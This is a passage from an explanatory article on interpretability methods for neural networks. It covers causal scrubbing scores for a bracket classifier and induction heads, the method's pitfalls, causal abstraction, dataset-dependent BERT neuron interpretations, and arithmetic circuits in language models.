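Redwood Research calls the claims "reasonably, but not completely, accurate", but a constant guess scores better than they do. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, and a predictor that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of 0.57. By the same formula, it would recover about 87%, compared with 72% for all three claims together. A member of the team acknowledged this but argued that the explanation was still meaningful, because the scrubbed model is overconfident and rescaling its outputs would probably bring its loss below that of a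 constant guess. The accuracy column gives this some support, since the scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Shlegeris later wrote, in a comment on *Causal scrubbing*, that he was "pretty confused" about how to interpret such scores.

These results also cover only part of the model's training data. The team used the randomly generated sequences and left out the tricky ones that had fooled other models, partly because this model struggled with them. The team said the tricky sequences might need a slightly different explanation.

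### Why more specific claims score lower

A more detailed claim about a model can score lower than a vaguer one. Claiming only that head 2.1 tests the depth leaves the head's internal workings unchanged. Claim 3 adds that only one yes-or-no fact matters at each position, so the algorithm replaces the head's input at every position with the input from a different sequence that shares that fact. If the added claim is slightly wrong, the mistake affects the output.

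With all three claims in place, one run of the model combines material from up to 51 sequences. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 account for four each, head 2.1 for 42, and the remaining terms for one. Head 2.1 is especially sensitive because a single position with a negative depth should be enough to make it signal "unbalanced". If each of 40 swaps had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, about a third of balanced sequences would get at least one. The errors also add up across claims, as the final loss of 1.22 is close to the sum of the losses with claim 2 (0.53) and with claim 3 (0.68).

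A drop can point to an assumption the researchers can fix. They first assumed that head 0.0 attends only to the current and later positions, and claims 1 and 3 together recovered 77%. When they accounted for its small amount of attention to earlier positions, this rose to 84%.

A high score for a vague claim is therefore weak evidence. At the extreme, a hypothesis can have a node for every node of the model, with each one storing all the information it receives. Two different inputs then never give the same value at any node, so no swaps are possible and the hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

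Causal scrubbing can reject wrong claims that do specify intermediate steps. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small hand-built graphs whose workings the researchers knew. One graph added four digits from left to right, and the researchers tested all 24 possible orders of addition as hypotheses. The correct order had a loss of zero, and so did the order that swaps only the first two digits, because that swap doesn't change any partial sum. The other orders had higher losses, which generally increased with the number of steps they got wrong.

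### Features that coincide in the dataset

Every swapped activation comes from an input in $D$. If two features are equal on every input in $D$, they allow the same swaps, so scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects.

Suppose a model always answers correctly whether a number is above 5, and the dataset is 2, 4, 7 and 9. A researcher proposes that the model detects odd numbers. Under this hypothesis, 7 and 9 are interchangeable, as are 2 and 4. Swapping the numbers within either pair doesn't change the model's answer, so the loss recovered is 100%. If the dataset also includes 8, the hypothesis makes it interchangeable with 2 and 4 because it is even, but the model answers "yes" for 8 and "no" for 2 and 4. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer after scrubbing.

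| Reference | Above 5? | Odd? | Error with four inputs | Error with 8 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | no | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 | 1/3 |
| 7 | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | yes | no | not in dataset | 2/3 |

With five inputs, the average error is 4/15, or about 27%. Shuffling the outputs would give an error of 48%, so the loss recovered falls from 100% to 44%.

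The drop would be much smaller if 8 were rare. If it made up 1% of the dataset and the other four numbers shared the rest equally, the wrong explanation would still recover 96%. So a broad dataset also has to contain a fair number of inputs on which the competing descriptions disagree. Redwood Research says the test "will not complain" if a researcher mistakes a detector of one feature for a detector of another, highly correlated feature.

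The researchers ran into this problem with the bracket classifier. They first assumed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 test only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and this version of claim 1 recovered 88%. The heads also seem to check whether the first bracket is "(", and adding this check to the claim raised the score to 93%. The two versions differ on sequences such as `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but starts with ")". Every such sequence also fails the depth test, so a correct algorithm doesn't need the extra check, and a researcher would have no particular reason to look for it. The team noted that the 88% alone would not have made it clear that anything was missing.

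A hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing when it describes a different computation that gives the same results on the dataset. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* has a graph that takes two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$, each from 1 to 9, and tests whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis "it tests whether $x_0 > x_1$" passes perfectly, because the two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers. With $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = 2$, the first condition is true (−1 is less than ½) but the second is false, so the hypothesis predicts the wrong output, and the test gives no warning of this. The paper concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

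### Hypotheses that the dataset is too small to test

A detailed hypothesis may allow swaps only between inputs that share a rare property. If no other input in the dataset has the property, the algorithm can only replace the reference with itself, and that part of the hypothesis passes untested. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular last name at three others, which probably occurs only once in a large collection of web pages. Researchers can avoid this problem if they can generate inputs with the required property instead of searching for them.

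Continuous features cause a related difficulty, since the algorithm swaps only inputs that agree exactly. If a component represents a quantity like 0.731, few other inputs will share that value, and the algorithm cannot use one with 0.732. The team tried a more general version in which the hypothesis specifies how likely each swap is, but several conceptual problems remained.

### Missing parts and errors that cancel

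A hypothesis can also score well because scrubbing removes something harmful. Suppose three parts of a model affect its preference for the right answer. A useful rule adds 3, a second part counteracts the rule and subtracts 1, and a third part adds 1, for a total of 3. If the hypothesis includes only the rule, scrubbing randomises the other two parts. If their average effect is then zero, the total is still 3, and the explanation seems complete even though it omits two of the three parts. Redwood Research gives the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small as a real example of parts that counteract a rule. On a dataset where the rule always works, such parts only do harm, so a narrow dataset makes this mistake more likely.

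Errors on different inputs can cancel too. In an example from *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last element is either 1 or −1. The model adds correctly except that its answer is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last element. Scrubbing then replaces this element at random:

- A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it exactly right.
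- A quarter of the time −1 becomes 1, and the error grows to 4.
- Half of the time nothing changes, and the error stays at 2.

The average error is still 2, against 6 for random labels, so the loss recovered is 100%. This kind of cancellation can't happen in a model that performs its task perfectly, because a swap cannot improve on a correct answer. The risk is greatest for models that do badly on the dataset, and *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* advises looking at the loss recovered on individual inputs instead of the average. Redwood's researchers used the average because part of what a model does on any one input may be noise, such as interference between overlapping features, and they didn't want to require an explanation to account for it.

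They found a related effect in the bracket classifier. They started from the version of claim 3 that recovered 77% and made it more specific by splitting head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and drawing most of them from separate sequences. More specific claims normally score lower, but this one scored 84%. A sequence sometimes carries a signal of imbalance even at a position where the depth isn't negative, and mixing terms from several sequences weakened that signal. They did not accept the improvement as legitimate, because the same hypothesis also allows drawing all the terms at a position from one sequence, which would have given 77% again.

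The choice of swaps can even insert correct answers that the model can't compute. The team imagined a guessing game with an easy and a hard mode, equally common, in which the answer is a bit that the model can't compute. In easy mode a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard mode a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model always replies "I don't know" for 0 points. It averages 0.25 points per game. The false hypothesis being tested is that the model outputs the right answer in hard mode and its guess in easy mode. For a hard game whose answer is 1, the algorithm picks from other inputs where the hypothesis predicts an output of 1. Half of these are easy games in which the model guessed 1, and inserting that guess earns 10 points. The scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points per game, about ten times as many as the real one.

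### The cost of following every path

The algorithm visits a node once for each path that leads from it to the output, since each path may need a different input. In the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. If each of 20 successive stages passes its result on by two routes, there are $2^{20}$ paths, or about a million. One of the developers confirmed the exponential growth in a comment on *Causal scrubbing* and said that Redwood had tried several times to fix it. The growth matters most for the detailed hypotheses that allow the strictest tests.

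### Letting an adversary refine the hypothesis

Redwood Research thought these failures could affect other methods too. It considered explanations of networks defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn a good one, which cannot happen to a mathematical proof. The researchers also suspected that no efficient test could reject every false explanation.

They proposed having an adversary try to change the score by making the hypothesis more specific. If adding a detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the example with three parts, the adversary would add the part that holds the rule back, and the score would fall from 3 to 2. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode, easy or hard, matters. Each game could then be replaced only by another in the same mode, and the average would return to 0.25.

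The remedy doesn't work for the sum that is always 2 too high. Making a hypothesis more specific divides the inputs into smaller groups and allows swaps only within each group. In any such group, replacing 1 with −1 is just as likely as the reverse, so the average error remains 2 whatever the adversary adds. A stronger adversary could choose the swaps directly. In the comments on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris suggested judging a hypothesis by the worst set of swaps it allows, and another commenter noted that picking the single worst replacement goes beyond refining the hypothesis. For example, always inserting a 1 as the last element raises the average error to 3 and exposes the mistake.

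Neither adversary can refute the odd-number hypothesis on the numbers 2, 4, 7 and 9, because every swap allowed by the hypothesis, or by any refinement of it, leaves the answer unchanged. An adversary would have to be able to add inputs, which the Redwood proposal did not include. The proposal also had other unsolved problems. An adversary may want to redraw the model in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and hypotheses that survive many rounds of refinement may be too complicated for a person to understand.

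### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and others developed a similar approach largely independently. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat both the network and its explanation as causal models, in which one can set a variable and follow the consequences. An explanation is correct if every change to the network has the same result, once translated into the explanation's terms, as the corresponding change to the explanation. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which set a component to the value it has on another input. Geiger and colleagues also use the framework to describe many other methods, including causal scrubbing, which they group with ablation.

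Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, while interchange interventions also include swaps that should change it. In the model with three numbers, a researcher could run (5,0,7) and give A its activation from (1,6,2). Under the hypothesis, neither number now counts as above 3, so the output should switch from "true" to "false". The empty hypothesis that stores everything automatically passes causal scrubbing, but here it has to predict the outcome of each swap. The usual score for interchange interventions also counts how often the model's output matches the predicted output on individual inputs, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

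Causal scrubbing is stricter than interchange interventions in other respects. It follows each path separately, so it can mix activations from more inputs in a single run, which sometimes exposes an error that interchange interventions miss. Each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

A reader of *Causal scrubbing* asked whether the method could also include swaps that should change the behaviour. One of the developers thought this might be a good idea but worried that such swaps would take the model too far from its normal operation. A correct account of how the model works on the dataset could then fail the test. Some of those failures might be informative to someone who wants to know how the model behaves outside that dataset.

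Interchange interventions still depend on the dataset, because the activations they insert come from inputs that a researcher chose. If we insert the activation for 7 into a run on 2 in the model that tests for numbers above 5, the answer changes to "yes", as it would if the model detected odd numbers. The results also match this false explanation for every other pair from 2, 4, 7 and 9, so it passes this test too. Testing 8 would reveal the error, because the model answers "yes" even though 8 is even.

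## Induction heads, an explanation revised under test

Redwood Research also tried causal scrubbing on induction in a small language model reading ordinary web text. Induction is the rule that if token B followed token A earlier in a text, B will probably follow A again. Elhage and colleagues had found attention heads that apply this rule in a two-layer attention-only model. They called these induction heads and described the simplest mechanism that could produce them.

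### Two heads that continue a repeated pattern

Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D", "urs" again. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The vector at "ley" now records that "urs" came just before.
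2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" attends to positions that have "urs" recorded as the preceding token. It finds "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" and raises its logit as the next token.

One layer isn't enough for this, because until the first head has acted, the vector at "ley" holds nothing about its neighbour.

A head gets its attention scores by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. The value is the information it copies from a position. In the proposed mechanism, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on what the previous-token head wrote, and the value only on the token at the position it is copied from.

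### Text filtered by its last token

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests these claims on a model with two attention layers of eight heads each. The researchers used attention patterns to pick out heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head.

They didn't score the explanation on all text. They first made a list of tokens after which induction tends to help, by comparing two ways of predicting whether B follows A. One used only how often B follows A in general. The other adjusted this for the current text:

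$$P(B \mid A) = \sigma\big(\ell + \beta(m - n)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit of the general frequency, $m$ counts the earlier occurrences of A that B followed, $n$ counts the other earlier occurrences of A, and $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a probability. If B follows A 1% of the time in general but followed it both times A appeared earlier in this text, a $\beta$ of 2 (chosen here for illustration) raises the prediction to 36%. A token went on the list if the adjustment lowered the average loss after it by at least a small margin.

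The researchers then kept every prediction that came right after a listed token, whether or not induction gave the right answer. They wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how it carries it out. If they had kept only successful repetitions, an explanation in which the heads copy indiscriminately could have scored as well as one in which they copy only under certain conditions.

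The model's loss on this text was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the outputs of both induction heads with those from another, randomly chosen sequence. Loss recovered here means the share of this 0.053 gap that an explanation closes. This baseline is much stricter than the shuffled outputs in the bracket test, because the rest of the model still works normally at a score of 0%. If shuffled outputs gave a loss of 2, for example, an explanation that scores 35% on the stricter scale would score 98% against them.

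### From 35% to 86%

The original mechanism recovered 35% of the loss. Redwood's researchers weren't very surprised, and some researchers who wrote an Anthropic paper on induction heads had guessed roughly that figure when asked. The table gives the loss recovered when Redwood's researchers scrubbed the inputs to the query, key or value alone, or to all three together.

| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All |
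|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Approximates three of those heads, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

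In every row, multiplying the first three figures gives the fourth to within two percentage points. For the original mechanism, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. One would expect this if a head needs the right query, key and value at the same time, and it explains how three claims that look partly right can combine into a poor explanation.

The first revision accounts for how the first layer changes each token's vector. In many first-layer heads, each token attends substantially to itself, so its vector changes in a predictable way before it reaches the second layer. The induction heads have probably learned to use these changed vectors. The revised explanation includes the average change but still takes the first layer's attention patterns from another sequence, so they carry no information about the current text.

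The second revision lets queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. In the "Dursley" example, both "D" and "urs" match, which is better evidence of a repetition than "urs" alone.

The third deals with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every copy of the current token. In the first layer all copies have the same vector, so the output is the same as if the head had attended only to its own position. The averaged attention pattern misses this because copies can be anywhere in a text, so the average spreads attention over many positions, most of which hold some other token in any given text. Running these three heads and head 0.0 untouched raised the score to 91%, but this explains little about what the four heads do. The researchers therefore split the output of each of the three heads into two parts, the output it would have if it attended only to its own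 position and a remainder. They took the remainder from another sequence, and this more specific explanation scored 86%.

Redwood Research's detailed account includes a further step that its main post omits, covering some of the exceptions in which head 0.0 doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the head skips back over a curly apostrophe to "I". Sorting positions into typical and atypical ones brought the score to 89%, although the researchers say this rule is clearly somewhat wrong too.

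### What 86% covers

Scoring only the filtered predictions is equivalent to making no claim about the rest. The researchers report that loss recovered falls when they score all tokens, but they don't say by how much. The size of the drop depends on how much the heads contribute elsewhere. For example, if half of their contribution came after listed tokens, where the explanation recovers 86%, and the explanation recovered 40% of the other half, the overall figure would be 63%.

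The filtered text is still far more varied than a set of templated sentences, because it comes from web pages on any subject and the researchers selected it by a single token. But they used the scores to guide their revisions, so 86% measures how well they could fit an explanation to this kind of text. It doesn't predict how well the explanation would do on other kinds, such as source code.

The hypotheses also leave open what the heads do with the information they receive. They specify only which information reaches the heads, with every node passing on all it receives, so a head that used the last three tokens for something other than induction could pass the same test. The researchers say in a footnote that heads 1.5 and 1.6 probably do other things as well, and that they use the name "induction heads" for simplicity.

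### One main role or several

Olah had objected to explanations built on narrow distributions, and Shlegeris replied in a 2023 exchange that the induction mechanism seemed to be one. It describes what some heads do on text where induction happens, but those heads also do an unknown amount of other work through other mechanisms. He granted that induction comes up in far more text than a task like indirect object identification does.

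Olah moderately disagreed. He thought that most induction heads are "at least primarily induction heads", perhaps with some superposition, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case. He had looked at what the heads do on many random pieces of text, though he said not very rigorously.

Olah also argued that Redwood's results corrected the description of what induction heads do, but didn't show that the heads have more than one role. In the same way, a researcher might say that a neuron detects golden retrievers, then find that it detects floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The researcher was wrong about what the neuron detects, but the neuron still has one role. Olah pointed out that Elhage and colleagues had already described heads that match longer patterns, and had presented the two-head version as the minimal one. He conceded that they had misunderstood the heads in their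 own two-layer model because of a bug in his code. Shlegeris agreed on reflection that the causal scrubbing results did not bear on the question.

That seems right, because most of the revisions add information that a head could use to do induction better, and the test doesn't cover text where the heads might be doing something else. The difference matters to Olah because an explanation of a head with one dominant role can still be useful, since the head's other roles interfere only slightly. If a component mostly does other things on a wider range of text, the explanation is misleading.

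### What else the heads do

Researchers usually find induction heads in larger models with a very unnatural input, a repeated sequence of random tokens. They look for heads that attend to the token after the current token's previous occurrence and raise its logit. Alexandre Variengien, in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, objects that this is a narrow distribution too. Repetition is one of the few patterns in this input that help with prediction, so a head that does something more complex on natural text may simply perform induction on the test. Anthropic found heads that score highly on this test but also track corresponding words between a sentence and its translation, even when the word order differs. In GPT-2 small, some of the highest-scoring heads belong to a circuit for choosing between names.

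*Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*, a post that Shlegeris cited, describes a head in a four-layer model that is an induction head in one circuit and roughly a previous-token head in another.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They examined the ten features most closely associated with each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs. They also checked one head, 10.2, without the autoencoder. It copies digits and completes web addresses, and ablating it affected the loss on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

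This supports Shlegeris about attention heads in general. It doesn't refute Olah, because the count doesn't measure how much each job matters. A head that did almost nothing but induction would still count as having several jobs if a few of its ten features were about something else.

The same paper gives a good example of a role that researchers had described too loosely. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5, which looked redundant. On random repeated text, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction predicts was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 for longer matches. Head 5.5's was already 0.7 with one matching token. Kissane and colleagues then took real passages with a longer match and changed one token so that only a single match remained. Attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but was still 0.43 in head 5.5. "Predict B after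 A" is therefore a poor description of head 5.1 on much ordinary text, although the head still performs induction.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a similar division between heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole words by their meaning. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The token-level heads were vital for copying nonsense, while the word-level heads handled tasks such as translating words. A test on random tokens would favour the token-level heads and could easily miss the word-level ones.

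Measurements over a whole corpus give Olah some support. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares each head in GPT-2 with its average behaviour across the corpus. Three induction heads were among the twenty heads that departed most from their averages, because their attention depends heavily on context. The previous-token heads that feed them ranked near the bottom, which fits Olah's view that previous-token heads are the clearer case. The result for the induction heads is harder to interpret, since any other job that depends on context would also produce a large departure.

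Explaining these heads doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in each of several models. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' improvement on repeated text, so other components must provide the rest.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to ablate an induction head across all text and measure how much of the damage occurs where an earlier pattern repeats. Olah should expect most of it to occur there.

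### Doubts about the scores

In a comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris admitted that loss recovered confused him and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He gave the scores for induction and the bracket classifier as numbers like 20% and 50%. The published scores were different: 86% or 89% for the final induction explanation, 35% for the original one and 72% for the bracket classifier. Scoring induction on all tokens would give a lower figure, but he doesn't say whether he got the 20% that way.

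At around 95% he would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct. Below that, he thought it plausible that the explanations were good enough for alignment work and also plausible that they were nearly useless. He proposed to judge them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. (He later gave up on this kind of interpretability research.)

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gave another reason for doubt by showing that gains and losses can cancel out. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) avoids this in a model of the same design by averaging the absolute change in loss at each token. Cutting the paths through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, compared with the net change of 0.053 in Redwood's test. The two figures may come from different selections of text, so they aren't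 directly comparable. But if individual changes are typically much larger than the net change, an explanation could recover most of the loss on average while getting many single predictions wrong.

Low scores might also mean that the test is too demanding. One commenter liked the method but worried that a legitimate circuit could fail it. Another had applied it to an explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic, which held up quite well, so low scores aren't inevitable.

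More recent work suggests that the causal scrubbing standard is hard to meet even in models built to be understood. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with most weights fixed at zero and found very small circuits, one with only seven nodes. They report that these circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", and they divide that standard into two conditions.

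The first condition is that activations with the same claimed meaning should be interchangeable. They tested this by allowing each node only two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. The second is that when the explanation calls a node irrelevant, any activation that node takes on training text should be an acceptable substitute. They used the average activation instead, and found in early experiments that the full condition was much harder to satisfy.

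Gao and colleagues argue that the weaker test isn't so bad, because an unrealistic activation should harm performance far more often than it helps. They also take their average over the whole training distribution, so a circuit can't leave out information merely because it is constant in the prompts for one task. They still think full confidence in a circuit will require some version of causal scrubbing.

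## A BERT neuron and arithmetic components on wider text

Olah thought that most induction heads have one main role wherever they are active. In two other cases, parts of a model seemed to have a clear role on one set of inputs and turned out to do something else on others. One case involves neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and the other is Olah's early work on arithmetic.

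### Reading a neuron from its top sentences

BERT represents sentences as vectors for use in other tasks. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took the vector that the last layer produces at a marker before the first word, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. It consists of 768 numbers, and they call each of these a neuron. (So "neuron" here means one number in a layer's output, not a unit inside an MLP layer.)

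Researchers often guess what a neuron represents by running many sentences through the model, sorting them by the neuron's value, and seeing what the top ones have in common. The same method works for a direction, which is any list of 768 weights. To score a sentence, they multiply each of its 768 neuron values by the corresponding weight and add the results. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

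Bolukbasi and colleagues first did this with 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The top sentences for neuron 221 all asked what a particular song means. They then repeated the search on two other datasets, using the same model. In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described a character taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have had a specific, consistent description of neuron 221 that was wrong on the other two datasets.

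To find out how common this is, the researchers added a fourth dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and compiled sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, some the top ten for a random direction, and some ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not how they had been selected.

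| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The top sentences clearly had something in common, but what they had in common depended on the dataset. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. (The counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, so this average probably rests on fewer than 25 different neurons.)

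The most worrying result in the table is that random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. There is no reason to expect training to give a randomly chosen direction a role, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a neuron has one.

### Why the pattern changes with the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space of sentence vectors. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. The sentences furthest in a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

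That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The second explanation is that similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours. If questions about songs form a cluster at the edge of the Quora data, every direction that points towards that edge will seem to represent songs. The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each to its nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are low on a scale up to 1, so it is hard to say how much of the effect clustering explains.

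The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. The most sceptical annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and the least sceptical found 1.6.

Some relationships between neurons and words did hold on all four datasets. For every neuron and each of 915 words, the researchers divided each dataset into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, from one group to the next. In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the neuron–word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four, though chance alone would produce less than one in ten million. Over nine in ten of the relationships found in one dataset therefore failed in at least one of the others. The words that passed most often included common ones such as "can", "is" and "are".

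Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. Merging the datasets wouldn't be enough. When they compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, the top ten in the merged data would all come from one dataset, hiding the pattern in the other. A researcher with broad data also has to look at sentences that activate the neuron less strongly.

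This study examines a weaker kind of evidence than causal scrubbing or even a circuit's faithfulness score. The researchers read sentences and never changed a neuron to see the effect on the output, so the results don't show that a circuit with a good faithfulness score will fail on other text. The researchers also studied only the last layer in detail, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same problem.

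### Olah's look at arithmetic

In the 2023 exchange, Olah described a similar illusion from his own work. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He immediately saw interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations, but the explanations failed when he went back to the full training distribution. All the components he thought had a particular function also did other things, and those were often their main function.

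Olah called this "a very casual investigation" and said it was far less rigorous than the causal scrubbing work. He gave no figures and didn't name the model or the components, so nobody can check the claim directly. Even if the claim is right, the components may have helped with arithmetic. A neuron that contributes to sums but mostly does something else would fit his description. An account of how the model adds could then be right even though the label "addition neuron" is misleading. Olah was sure his explanation was incomplete on arithmetic too, but he was "100x more worried" that it had been misleading about the general situation.

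He strongly suspected that a very nice explanation existed but was too entangled with superposition for anyone to understand without dealing with superposition first. If he was right, a method that separates overlapping features should find some that perform a step of addition in many kinds of text and do little else.

### Many small rules in place of one algorithm

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic much more carefully, but on inputs as narrow as Olah's. Every prompt had four tokens: a number, one of the four basic operators, another number and an equals sign. They used four models but reported mainly on Llama3-8B, for which the numbers and answers ran from 0 to 1,000. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

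In the circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Within those MLP layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough to answer the arithmetic problems correctly.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =", and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different features, such as an even first number. Each rule slightly raises the logit of the right answer, and together the rules can single it out. The rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and adding a rule for results that end in 8 leaves only 158, 168 and 178. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An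 automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one type of rule.

They then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts where the rule should apply, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. The partial drop makes sense if several rules support each answer. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to a prompt at once lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

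This is good evidence about how the models solve bare arithmetic problems. It provides little evidence about what the neurons do elsewhere, because the main experiments contain no ordinary text. The researchers also used mean ablation over arithmetic prompts, so the circuit could omit components that distinguish arithmetic from other text. Even within arithmetic, the neurons differed substantially between operators. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were not important for any of the others. All of this is consistent with Olah's experience.

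### Adding six to August

More recent work shows that some of the components used for sums are also active in questions that don't look like sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around its circular representation of the months.

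They tested this by taking activations from the prompt "6+8=" and inserting them into an unrelated question about months, which should make the model answer "February". They did the same with weekdays and hours, and the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each task. They also inserted activations from month questions into sums, and the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. For many of the month questions that the model got wrong, it still computed the right sum. In one MLP layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, performed the addition for all four tasks.

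Here an explanation developed for written sums made correct predictions about questions in ordinary English, so an explanation developed on a narrow range of inputs can hold on other inputs. But the new questions still require addition. Olah had noticed that his components did other things in text that required no addition, and these experiments don't cover such text.

### Addition in tables and citations

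In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied addition in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features instead of neurons. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. It uses up to 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active at any token. They trained it on a mix of general text and the model's fine-tuning data, so they had not selected the features for arithmetic.

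For 36 + 59, the researchers found two kinds of path through the model. One estimates the answer as roughly 92. The other handles the last digits. It contains a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and that supports answers ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed.

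They then looked at where the "6 plus 9" feature was active in general text. One case was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute when an observation ended. The observation began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the correct answer was 45. Another case was a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. To check that the feature mattered here, they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9". The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit.

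This partly supports Olah's guess. The feature's role takes only a few words to state and is the same in sums, astronomical tables and bibliographies. Researchers probably could not have learned that from arithmetic expressions alone.

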